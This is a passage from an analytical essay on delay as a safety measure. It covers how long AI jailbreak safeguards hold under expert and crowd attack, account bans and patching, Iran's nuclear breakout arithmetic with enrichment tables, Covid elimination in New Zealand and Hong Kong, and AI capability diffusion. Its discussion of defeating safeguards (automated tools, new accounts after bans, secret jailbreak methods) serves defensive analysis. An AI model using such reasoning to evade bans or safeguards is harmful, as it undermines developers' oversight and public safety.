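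An average can also leave out the people who failed. Participants spent a total of 1,736 hours on Anthropic's version for everyday use and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. Under a constant hazard rate, the usual estimate of the average is total hours divided by the number of failures, which gives 1,736 hours, or 58 times the finder's own figure. Both figures are valid, but the first counts only the successful attacker's time, while the second counts the whole group's time per success. Comparing one system's 30 hours with another's 1,736 would therefore be badly misleading.

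A more useful report would give points on the security function, such as the share of skilled attackers still unsuccessful after one, ten and a hundred hours. A developer could compare these figures with the time it needs to respond. Testers would need many attackers per system and would have to count those who gave up. Few published tests approach this standard, partly because experts' time is expensive.

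### From one expert to a hundred

A rating based on one attacker can also overstate how long a safeguard will last when many people attack it at once. Suppose an expert takes seven hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with a constant hazard rate. The chance that one expert has not succeeded after t hours is exp(−t/7). If 100 experts work independently, the chance that none has succeeded is exp(−t/7) raised to the 100th power, or exp(−100t/7). The average time to the first success is therefore 7/100 of an hour, or about four minutes.

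The group still spends seven hours of effort on average, but spread across 100 people. Littlewood and colleagues gave the general formula for n attackers who each spend an effort eᵢ:

R(e₁, …, eₙ) = exp(−λ Σeᵢ)

Here λ is the hazard rate per unit of effort. Only the total effort matters, so many small attacks are as dangerous as a few large ones. The researchers called this approach "very naïve" and doubted that real attackers are independent. Attackers may all use the same few ideas, for instance. If 100 experts try the same ideas in the same order and at the same speed, they take as long as one expert would.

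The four minutes also depend on there being no learning phase. Suppose an expert must study a system for five hours before having any chance of success, and then needs another two hours on average. One expert would still take seven hours on average, but 100 experts would need five hours and about one minute, because extra people shorten only the last part. A developer who needs an hour to react would have time only with the safeguard that requires study, although a test with a single expert might give the same result for both.

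Anthropic's public test suggests that an expert's seven-hour average can't simply be scaled up to predict how many jailbreaks a crowd will find. Participants spent 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak, while an expert averaging seven hours for each would have found about 530 in that time. The systems were different, and most participants were probably less skilled than the institute's specialists.

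How long a safeguard lasts also depends on how many hours attackers spend on it each week. In the test, the public spent about 3,700 hours in one week, and the safeguard lasted for most of that week. At a combined 10 hours a week, the same effort would have taken about seven years. A safeguard on an obscure model may therefore last for years and then fail within days of the model becoming popular.

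### Shared methods and automated attacks

All these calculations cover only the first successful breach. Littlewood and colleagues expected some weaknesses to produce clusters of breaches, with little effort needed after the first. The AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which used a public method and took 10 minutes, suggests how little effort later breaches may need.

Attackers can also share their failed attempts. Littlewood and colleagues gave the example of someone guessing passwords from a fixed list without repeating any. Each wrong guess leaves fewer to try, and the attacker could sell the list of failures to somebody else. The work needed to defeat a safeguard can therefore fall considerably before its owner sees any breach.

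People who find a method may also keep it secret, which limits how many others can use it but makes it harder for the developer to learn that there is anything to fix.

AI tools change how much a person can do in an hour. In the 2026 trials, nobody in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Inside the programme, people who attacked the version for everyday use made about 114 attempts an hour, so some of them had probably also automated part of their work.

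If software makes most of the attempts, a rating in expert hours is incomplete without a list of the attacker's tools, which ratings for safes include. The rating will also go out of date faster than a safe's, which UL reviews every seven years. The institute found a 40-fold change in the hours needed between models released six months apart.

Automation also makes it easy to run 100 attackers at once, but they would probably not be independent, because copies of one AI model tend to try similar methods. A hundred copies might exhaust the obvious methods in minutes and then find little more, much like the Chalmers students in their innovative phase. A mixture of different models and human experts would come closer to the calculated four minutes.

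### Bans and patches as the response

A rating in hours is a protection time, which by Schwartau's inequality must exceed the combined time for detection and reaction. For a closed AI model, the reaction is usually to ban the account or patch the safeguards. The published times were mostly measured without these reactions. OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement during the institute's tests so that the testers could probe individual parts, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the public demonstration.

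Anthropic says that outside a test it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Real attackers would also lack the automated grader that told participants in the demonstration whether an answer was detailed enough. They would have to follow the instructions to find out, which is slower and harder. Both differences suggest the safeguard would have held longer in ordinary use.

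A ban cuts an attack short. Suppose a company bans an account after an hour of suspicious activity, and an expert would need seven hours on average to defeat the safeguards, at a constant hazard rate. The expert has a 13% chance of succeeding before the ban. If they open a new account after each ban, they will need about seven and a half accounts on average. Bans add little delay if accounts are free and anonymous, but they could add more than a stronger classifier would if each account requires an identity check. An attacker might also avoid bans by practising on other systems, which is one reason Littlewood and colleagues wanted to count effort spent there.

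Bans are most useful against attackers who need many answers, because they have to keep using the jailbreak after finding it, and every exchange gives the company another chance to notice. Someone who needs a single answer may have it before anybody reads the alert.

Patching limits how long a discovered method remains useful. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak 30 days after each fix, on average, and the company takes three days to detect and repair it. The model is open to attack for 3 days out of every 33, or 9% of the time. Doubling the time to discovery would cut this to 5%, while detecting and repairing each jailbreak in one day would cut it to 3%. A company with a slow response may therefore gain more by speeding it up than by making jailbreaks take longer to find.

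This calculation assumes that each patch restores the safeguards to full strength. But a patch may block one method and leave similar ones working, in which case testers will find the next one sooner. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that testers reported for GPT-5.6, yet they found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing before launch. Companies also need to check that a repair works. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour attack, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

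The three-day repair time also depends on the company finding out that its safeguard has been defeated. The institute reports its discoveries to developers, and Anthropic pays people to report theirs. But a criminal has reason to stay quiet, so detection could take weeks or months, even at a company that patches within hours of a report. Paying outside researchers for reports may therefore add more delay than spending the same money on faster patching.

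Bans and patches don't affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the only delay is the 20 minutes that the institute measured. Anyone who receives an already altered copy faces no delay.

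## Iran's nuclear programme and the one-year breakout target

Testers rate safes and AI safeguards by attacking them. Nobody can run such a test on a government that might build a nuclear weapon, so analysts calculate its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Breakout time shaped the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme after talks with the United States and five other powers. The United States aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

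The negotiators openly pursued delay. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, their realistic goal was to make breakout harder and less attractive, since Iran already had the scientific and industrial capacity to build a bomb. Iran says its programme is peaceful, and US intelligence agencies believe it stopped working on weapons in 2003.

### How the limits add up to a year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5%, and bombs use about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and the breakout time in years is roughly

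T = (m × w) / (n × s)

Here m is the number of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium needed, w is the work per kilogram, n is the number of centrifuges, and s is the work each one does in a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as the benchmark for one bomb, so m is about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The Washington Institute, a think tank, gives values of w from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) uses an s of 0.8 units a year for the IR-1, Iran's oldest centrifuge model. The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s, which together could do 4,048 units of work a year.

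| Starting material | Work per kg of 90% uranium | Work for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 170 | 4,734 | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 63 | 1,758 | 5 months |
| 19.75% | 17.7 | 492 | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 4.8 | 133 | 12 days |

(The last row uses Lincy and Milhollin's figure for w, which rests on slightly different assumptions about waste.)

Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 97% of the work needed to reach 90%, because most of the effort goes into the early stages, when there is far more material to process. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 288 kg of natural uranium, but only about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%.

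The times in the table apply only if Iran has as much of the starting material as it needs. The agreement capped its stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. That is enough to make 7.4 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about a quarter of a bomb's worth. Iran would have had to make the other 20.4 kg from natural uranium. Making the full amount would have taken about 3,940 units of work, or 11.7 months.

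Neither limit alone would have been enough for a one-year breakout time. In 2015 Iran had about 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 more powerful IR-2s installed, according to *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a Harvard Belfer Center guide to the agreement. By the same arithmetic, breakout would have taken 2.5 months if Iran had kept all of them and cut only its stockpile, and about five months if it had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched gas.

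The formula gives minimum times because it assumes that every machine works perfectly. With all the centrifuges and the full stockpile, it gives about five weeks, but the Belfer guide puts the real figure at two to three months.

The one-year figure also depended on the IAEA's benchmark for how much uranium a bomb needs. Lincy and Milhollin report that some experts think 7 kg would be enough for a moderately skilled designer who accepted a yield slightly below that of the Hiroshima bomb. Iran could have made that much from its permitted stockpile in about six weeks, not counting losses in turning the gas into metal.

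### What the year was for

The US negotiators wanted a breakout time of a year so that other countries could organise a response if Iran tried to make a bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Barack Obama's National Security Council, gave this explanation in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Inspectors would notice the extra enrichment, and governments could then try diplomacy and sanctions or prepare a military strike. Only the time left after detection counted. If detection took a month, a one-year breakout would leave eleven months for the response, and a two-month breakout would leave one.

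Besides enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would have needed to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it, and build a device to detonate it. When the talks ended in 2015, US intelligence agencies thought these steps would take about a year and that Iran could work on them while it enriched the uranium. On that estimate, a finished bomb would have taken about a year with or without the agreement.

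The agreement did increase how much of that year inspectors could watch. Enrichment at known sites is relatively easy to detect, and the Arms Control Association notes that Iran could hide the later steps more easily. With a two-month breakout time, Iran could have produced its weapons-grade uranium early and moved it to a secret site for the remaining ten months of work. With a one-year breakout time, most of the material would have stayed in known plants, where inspectors could measure it and aircraft could strike it.

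The breakout calculation left out secret plants, which US officials long considered the more likely route to a weapon. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges in a hidden plant could make enough uranium for one weapon in four months, starting from natural uranium, and would need a space about twice the size of an ice hockey rink. The agreement addressed this risk through inspections, including access to undeclared sites. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the breakout figure had been useful for structuring the negotiations and for "selling it politically". Those are good reasons to use a simple measure, even though it omits part of the risk.

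### Limits with expiry dates

The restrictions ended in stages. The dates below count from January 2016, when the agreement took effect.

| When | What Iran could then do |
| --- | --- |
| After year 8 | Make parts of its most advanced centrifuges, the IR-6 and IR-8 |
| After year 10 (January 2026) | Start replacing the IR-1s with better machines |
| By the end of year 13 | Have a few thousand IR-2m or IR-4 machines in place of the IR-1s |
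| After year 15 (January 2031) | Enrich any amount, to any level, at any site |

Critics thought the agreement's duration was too short. Albright (2014), a former nuclear inspector, told the US Senate during the negotiations that an agreement should last about 20 years. After the Associated Press obtained Iran's confidential plan for years 9 to 13, his organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), calculated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. The Arms Control Association expected Iran's total enrichment capacity to stay the same from year 9 to year 13. The Belfer guide contains conflicting estimates of breakout time in year 15, from a few weeks to three months.

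Obama conceded in a 2015 interview with NPR that breakout time might shrink almost to zero after 13 to 15 years, but said a future president would still have every option, including force, and would know much more about Iran's programme. He hoped the agreement might strengthen moderates in Iran, though he said its value didn't depend on that. Diplomats could also use the time to negotiate an extension. The right comparison was with no agreement, under which breakout time might fall to weeks or days much sooner, according to the Belfer guide.

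This defence seems right that a threat returning in year 15 is better than the same threat in year 2, unless the delay makes it worse. But the rest of the argument relied on governments using the extra time, and the agreement did not require them to negotiate a successor.

The dispute was never settled, because the agreement broke down before any of the limits in the table expired. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, just over two years after the agreement took effect. He gave the expiry dates as one of his reasons, so they may have shortened the delay by weakening political support for the agreement.

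### From a year to less than a week

Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, and it installed thousands of more powerful centrifuges. Breakout time fell to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). A US State Department official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

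Lincy and Milhollin calculate that by May 2025 Iran's two main plants could do about 130 units of enrichment work a day, nearly twelve times as much as the 5,060 permitted IR-1 centrifuges. Producing a bomb's worth of uranium takes about 133 units if the starting material is already enriched to 60%, so the theoretical minimum breakout time was about a day.

State Department officials said returning to the old limits would lengthen breakout time, but to less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. CSIS, a Washington think tank, raised the same concern in *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, warning that Iran could ship out its uranium and dismantle its machines, but its engineers would keep what they had learned. The Institute for Science and International Security was more critical in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, calling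 a renewed deal "but a short-term fix" because Iran could quickly rebuild whatever it took apart.

### How long did the 2025 strikes delay Iran?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. Officials soon disagreed about the effect. Trump said the enrichment facilities were "completely and totally obliterated", but a US official told NPR that an intelligence assessment had found "limited" damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow (Michigan Public, 2025). Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the attacks had set Iran back "many years". In July Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell put the delay at one to two years.

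US intelligence agencies later estimated a shorter delay. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a complete weapon in about three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026. The difference between the midpoints of these ranges is about six months. The estimate did not change after the first two months of the war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026, partly because the US attacks focused on conventional military targets.

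Some of these figures measure different things. Rebuilding a large enrichment industry could take years, but Iran wouldn't need one to make a single bomb. The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Based on Lincy and Milhollin's figures, one cascade (a linked group) of 174 IR-6 centrifuges could enrich enough of it for one bomb to weapons grade in about six weeks. Iran would first have to recover the uranium, some of which is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, and get a cascade working. Destroying thousands of centrifuges therefore adds less delay than removing this stockpile would.

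The estimates also assume that Iran starts work immediately. US agencies thought the strikes might have set Iran back only six months if it had begun repairs straight away, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which summarises a New York Times report from July 2026. Thirteen months after the strikes, the agencies still saw no move to restart enrichment, though Iran had moved centrifuges into a fortified site under Pickaxe Mountain. The actual delay was already more than twice the six-month minimum.

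The strikes made detection harder, however much time they gained. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and has not been able to inspect the bombed sites since. In September 2026 its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By November the agency still did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

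That month Iran said it would keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and its conditions were met. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* (Stephen N R) found no verified evidence that Iran had used the lack of inspections to move closer to a bomb. Peace talks remained stalled in early December, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Foreign intelligence agencies may still notice a breakout attempt, but nobody can now check the size of the stockpile, the most important number in calculating breakout time.

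Breakout time also doesn't measure how likely Iran is to try to build a weapon. The Jerusalem Post reports that US agencies believe the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of the 2026 war intensified the country's nuclear ambitions. They think his son and successor, Mojtaba, wants a weapon more than his father did, although much of their information about him predates the war.

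### Osirak and the risk of provoking a faster effort

Iraq is the best-studied case of an attack having this effect. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons but had no dedicated programme to build them. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started one in secret.

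Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack caused some delay, because Iraq turned from plutonium to enriched uranium, a slower and more difficult route. But the new programme had a clear goal and far more support from Saddam, and inspectors didn't know about it. The programme was very inefficient, but it had still brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later.

A strike can lengthen the time a government needs to build a bomb and still make a bomb more likely. Suppose a government has a 5% chance per year of deciding to build a bomb, and would then need one year. The chance that it has a bomb within five years is about 18%. If a strike adds six months to the work but raises the yearly chance of that decision to 15%, the chance of a bomb within five years rises to 41%. Anyone who measured only the delay would count this strike as a success.

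Historians dispute how much the attack changed Saddam Hussein's intentions. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, argued in 2011 that Saddam had wanted a bomb since the 1970s, partly so that Arab armies could fight Israel without fear of its nuclear weapons. If so, the attack probably accelerated an existing ambition. It's also unclear how useful the reactor would have been for making weapons. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard to produce plutonium there unnoticed, but Iraq could have expelled them later.

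No one can know how far Iraq would have got by 1991 if Israel had left the reactor alone. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, and UN inspectors then dismantled its nuclear programme. Defenders of the attack argue that without it, the United States and its allies might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in that war. But Israel could not have planned on the invasion of Kuwait, and if Saddam had waited a few more years to invade, he might have had a bomb by then.

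## Keeping Covid-19 out until vaccines arrived

The Covid-19 pandemic allows a comparison between two similar delays, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened in Iraq without the attack on Osirak. New Zealand and Hong Kong each prevented widespread infection for about two years, until the Omicron variant spread through both in early 2022. By then New Zealand had vaccinated nearly all of its older people, compared with about half in Hong Kong.

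### Why a later infection can be less deadly

The number of people an epidemic kills can be written as

deaths = N × a × f

Suppose a government holds off an epidemic for two years, and then the same share of people catch the virus with the same chance of dying. The people who die have gained up to two years of life, but the number of deaths is the same. To reduce deaths, people have to use the delay to lower either the share of the population who become infected or the share of infected people who die. Vaccination, better treatment and spare hospital capacity can all lower the share of infected people who die.

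Hong Kong's records suggest how much treatment and hospital capacity mattered. Antiviral drugs first became available there around the peak of the Omicron outbreak. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that before that peak, 9.4% of unvaccinated people aged 65 or over with confirmed infections died. At the peak of the next wave, a few months later, the figure was 3.0%. The drugs probably explain only part of this fall, because some people infected in the later wave would have had immunity from an earlier infection.

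Hospitals were also less crowded by then. During the worst weeks of the outbreak, cases were about three times as likely to end in death as they were earlier or later in the outbreak. Xin, Law and colleagues attribute this to extreme pressure on health care (*Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*, 2025).

### Two years of control, then Omicron

Hong Kong closed its schools in late January 2020 and had ended its first two waves by the end of April. It contained two more over the following year. In the second half of 2021, 98% of the cases it found were in people arriving from abroad.

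New Zealand closed its border and had a seven-week national lockdown from March to May 2020. It then kept the virus from spreading in the community, apart from small outbreaks, until the Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021. The government abandoned elimination that December and switched to limiting harm from infections in February 2022, according to PHCC, a New Zealand public health research group.

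Omicron spread too easily for the old controls to contain it. Yang and colleagues estimated how many others each infected person in Hong Kong would infect at the start of a wave. An epidemic shrinks only when this number is below 1. In the third wave it was 2.6, and using every available control at full strength would have cut it to 0.6. At the start of the Omicron wave it was 9.3, and the same controls would have cut it only to 3.1. The time to failure therefore depended on when a much more contagious variant appeared, which no government could control.

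The main comparison comes from *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage*, a US Centers for Disease Control report of April 2022 in which Smith, Hakim and colleagues analysed Hong Kong's outbreak up to 21 March. The table adds the NZ Herald's figure for New Zealanders aged 80 and over, as well as excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier years. Xin and colleagues estimated excess deaths for Hong Kong. New Zealand's figure comes from *Long-term mortality study highlights effectiveness of New Zealand COVID-19 public health measures*, a summary by MRINZ, a medical research institute in Wellington.

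| | New Zealand | Hong Kong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First brought under control | By June 2020 | By the end of April 2020 |
| Large Omicron outbreak | From February 2022 | From January 2022 |
| Two doses when it began, aged 60 and over | 95% | 49% |
| Two doses when it began, aged 80 and over | More than 90% | 18% |
| Highest daily deaths per million, as of the April 2022 report | 2.1 | 37.7 |
| Excess deaths per million in 2022 | About 660 | About 1,840 |

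Hong Kong's highest daily death rate was 18 times New Zealand's, but its excess deaths over the year were less than three times as high. The yearly figures are a better guide to the total harm because New Zealand's outbreak began later, so the April report covered less of it, and because a slow-spreading outbreak can kill many people without a high daily peak.

Estimates of excess deaths depend on how many people would have died anyway. In *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025) raised their estimate for 2020 to 2023 from 0.7% to 2.0% of expected deaths, or 2,849 people. Recorded deaths had not changed, but new official population estimates showed fewer very old people than earlier ones had, which lowered the number of expected deaths. The result also depends on which earlier years are used as the baseline, and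 ranges from 316 fewer deaths than expected to 4,073 more. Even the highest figure is about 800 per million over four years, less than half of Hong Kong's excess in 2022 alone.

Life expectancy in Hong Kong that year was more than two years below its earlier trend for both men and women, according to *Estimating changes in life expectancy in Hong Kong during the COVID-19 pandemic*. It partly recovered in 2023.

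### Why many older people in Hong Kong were unvaccinated

Hong Kong did not lack vaccines. It had offered two kinds free of charge since February 2021, more than ten months before the outbreak.

One explanation for the low vaccine coverage is that successful control made vaccination seem less urgent. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, along with the government's intention to continue containment however many people were vaccinated. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility of complacency but say the reasons are unclear, and neither group tested the idea.

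Some evidence fits the idea that people were slower to get vaccinated when they saw little risk of infection. In telephone surveys, Hong Kong residents saw Covid-19 as less of a risk in the quiet months of 2021. An earlier survey in mainland China found that older people were more willing to be vaccinated if they thought they were at high risk of infection. Vaccination also sped up abruptly when the outbreak came. Hong Kong took ten months to give two doses to 18% of people aged 80 and over, and then less than three months to reach 39%. However, the government was also targeting older people for vaccination by then, so fear of infection may not explain all of the increase.

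Successful control can't be the whole explanation. New Zealand and Singapore had also kept infections low, and both had given two doses to more than 90% of people aged 80 and over. In Hong Kong itself, 80% of people aged 30 to 59 had received two doses, although they had lived through the same two years of few infections. Any complacency must have affected older people, or the officials and doctors responsible for them, far more than everyone else.

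Distrust of the vaccines probably mattered too. *Outbreak control management*, a review of Hong Kong's response, links hesitancy to doubts about the vaccines' safety, effectiveness and country of manufacture. It also reports that hesitancy rose after new waves of infection, when complacency should have fallen. The journalist Rhoda Kwan, writing in the medical journal BMJ, blamed Hong Kong's handling of vaccination.

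The evidence is therefore too weak to say that success itself kept older people from being vaccinated. The argument is more plausible if it is about the government's plans. Yang and colleagues contrast Hong Kong with Singapore, which treated containment as a temporary measure until it had vaccinated its most vulnerable people. In New Zealand, the Delta outbreak gave people an immediate reason to get vaccinated, and from October 2021 the government focused on raising coverage so that it could loosen restrictions. Hong Kong had neither a large outbreak that year nor a plan to end containment. People who debate slowing AI also disagree about whether the extra time would be used well.

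### What the comparison cannot show

Vaccination was not the only difference between Hong Kong and New Zealand, and comparing national totals can't separate the effects of each difference. Hong Kong is far more crowded. More than a fifth of its residents are 65 or over, and a larger share of its older people live in care homes than in most countries, according to *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality*. Many people in Hong Kong had received Sinovac's inactivated-virus vaccine, while New Zealand relied mainly on Pfizer's mRNA vaccine. Protection also fades, and only 2% of Hong Kong residents aged 80 and over had received a booster.

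Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within Hong Kong avoids some of the problems of comparing different places, because both groups faced the same outbreak in the same crowded city. Smith and colleagues reported that unvaccinated people aged 60 and over were 21 times as likely to die of Covid-19 as those with at least two doses. This is probably an overestimate, because their rates appear to use the number of people vaccinated by late March, many of whom were vaccinated only partway through the outbreak. Using the number vaccinated by 23 December gives a ratio of about 6, which is too low because it counts people vaccinated after that date as unvaccinated for the whole outbreak.

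By these two methods, Hong Kong would have had 50% to 75% fewer deaths among people aged 60 and over, or about 2,800 to 4,200 fewer by 21 March, if everyone in that group had died at the same rate as vaccinated people of a similar age. The true number could be smaller if the frailest people were the least likely to be vaccinated, or larger because hospitals with fewer severe cases would have had more room to treat the rest.

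Other places in the region fit the same pattern. *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality* reports that, at the peak of each place's Omicron outbreak in early 2022, deaths were above normal by 169% in Hong Kong, 71% in South Korea, 44% in Taiwan and 34% in Singapore. Singapore is also crowded, so crowding alone is unlikely to explain Hong Kong's larger increase.

### New Zealand had no plan B

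New Zealand used its time better than Hong Kong, but the first report of a royal commission, an independent public inquiry, found that the "breathing room" between June 2020 and August 2021 was "not used to best effect", as quoted in The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). Officials had apparently planned to continue elimination until about 90% of people in every population group had been vaccinated. The Delta variant arrived before the country reached that level, and there was no backup plan. Chris Hipkins, then the minister in charge of the Covid-19 response, told the commission that "we had everyone focused on 'right now'".

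Auckland's long lockdown then served as a second delay, giving people more time to get vaccinated, though it no longer had much chance of eliminating the virus. By the end of 2021 more than 80% of New Zealanders had received two doses. The commission's first report estimates that vaccination saved 6,500 lives and prevented 45,000 hospital admissions.

The commission's two reports disagree on whether that lockdown lasted too long. The first considered its length justified because Māori and Pacific communities needed time to catch up on vaccination. The second found that it had gone on longer than needed, according to RNZ (2026). But the first report also says a faster rollout in those communities would probably have shortened the lockdown. Māori and Pacific health providers had wanted to start earlier, and Pacific providers had proposed drive-through and pop-up clinics, but officials concentrated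 on fixed vaccination sites.

The second report, NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned's *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), concludes that the country did well overall but didn't adapt early enough to later variants. It recommends presenting elimination as temporary from the start, according to Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*. That would make it harder for officials to put off planning for its end, and might make the end less of a shock to the public. The commission heard that decision-makers had been reluctant to announce the end of elimination because they feared the public's reaction.

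### What the delay cost

New Zealand's border controls separated families for years. About 230,000 arrivals passed through its quarantine hotels by June 2022, but there were too few rooms to meet demand, and people abroad called the booking system a "cruel lottery". Some missed the deaths and funerals of relatives. Hong Kong suspended 12 of its 15 border crossings and held some travellers in quarantine for up to 21 days. Daily arrivals fell from more than 150,000 to under 3,000.

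Both places also closed schools. In New Zealand, attendance and achievement fell, especially among Māori and Pacific students, poorer students and those in Auckland. Hong Kong reopened its schools when there were few local cases and closed them again in later waves. But countries that let the virus spread closed schools too, so keeping the virus out caused only part of this lost schooling. New Zealand's students had less disruption than those in most other wealthy countries, and New Zealanders spent less time in lockdown than people in many other places.

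The controls also affected other illnesses. Hong Kong had about 1,800 excess deaths from causes other than Covid-19 in 2020, about ten times the 181 local deaths from the virus. Xin and colleagues suggest that people may have delayed or avoided medical care. New Zealand's death rate from other causes fell that year by about 445 per million, according to MRINZ. But people there missed cancer screenings, fewer children were vaccinated, and waits for surgery grew longer. Some of these disruptions may cause deaths years later. Trust in government also declined, and the commission found that some people remain hostile to public institutions.

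New Zealand's excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 were 2.0% of the expected number, while many comparable countries had close to 10%. At 10%, New Zealand would have had about 11,000 more deaths. Hong Kong's excess deaths in 2022 were 27% of a normal year's deaths. That is nearly 7% of the deaths expected over the same four years, without counting any excess in the other three. Hong Kong may have done somewhat better than countries that never kept the virus out, but its residents had accepted two years of restrictions for a much smaller benefit than New Zealanders received.

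## Holding back dangerous AI capabilities while defenders prepare

New Zealand used much of its time without widespread Covid-19 to vaccinate people, and defenders against dangerous AI capabilities may have a similar chance to prepare. Skills such as finding software flaws that criminals could exploit tend to appear first in a few expensive systems and reach everyone else months or years later. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She wants governments and companies to use it to prepare.

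Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI systems away from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks this would fail because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in the soil of a large garden were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch almost everybody. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling even real uranium, which is scarce and hard to enrich, has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

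### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance p of an AI model as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h is the computation that money buys, and f_a is the performance developers can get from that computation. Chips and algorithms improve, so the same money buys a better model each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The access effect is that the same performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it.

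Computation per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together these trends would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. The prices that Pilz and colleagues report fit this rate well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving about every six months. Two years after GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a halving about every seven months.

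If the cost halves every h months, a developer with a budget of B can reproduce a model that originally cost C after

T = h × log₂(C/B)

The table uses an h of 6.5 months and an original cost of $100 million, the upper end of reported costs for OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Budget | Time until that budget is enough |
| --- | --- |
| $50 million | 6.5 months |
| $10 million | 1.8 years |
| $1 million | 3.6 years |
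| $100,000 | 5.4 years |

The time a capability stays out of reach grows with the logarithm of its development cost, so doubling the cost adds only six and a half months. The real times could be longer than those in the table, because leading companies increasingly keep their best algorithms secret.

These times apply only to people who train their own models. If a company releases the weights of an equally capable model, others can use it without paying to train their own. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore often a better guide to the length of the buffer. The AI Security Institute's 2025 trends report estimated that lag at four to eight months for general ability, but a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly.

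The performance effect helps defenders somewhat. By the time a small group can match last year's best model, the leading companies usually have a better one, which they could use to find and fix software flaws first. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one.

### What preparation involves

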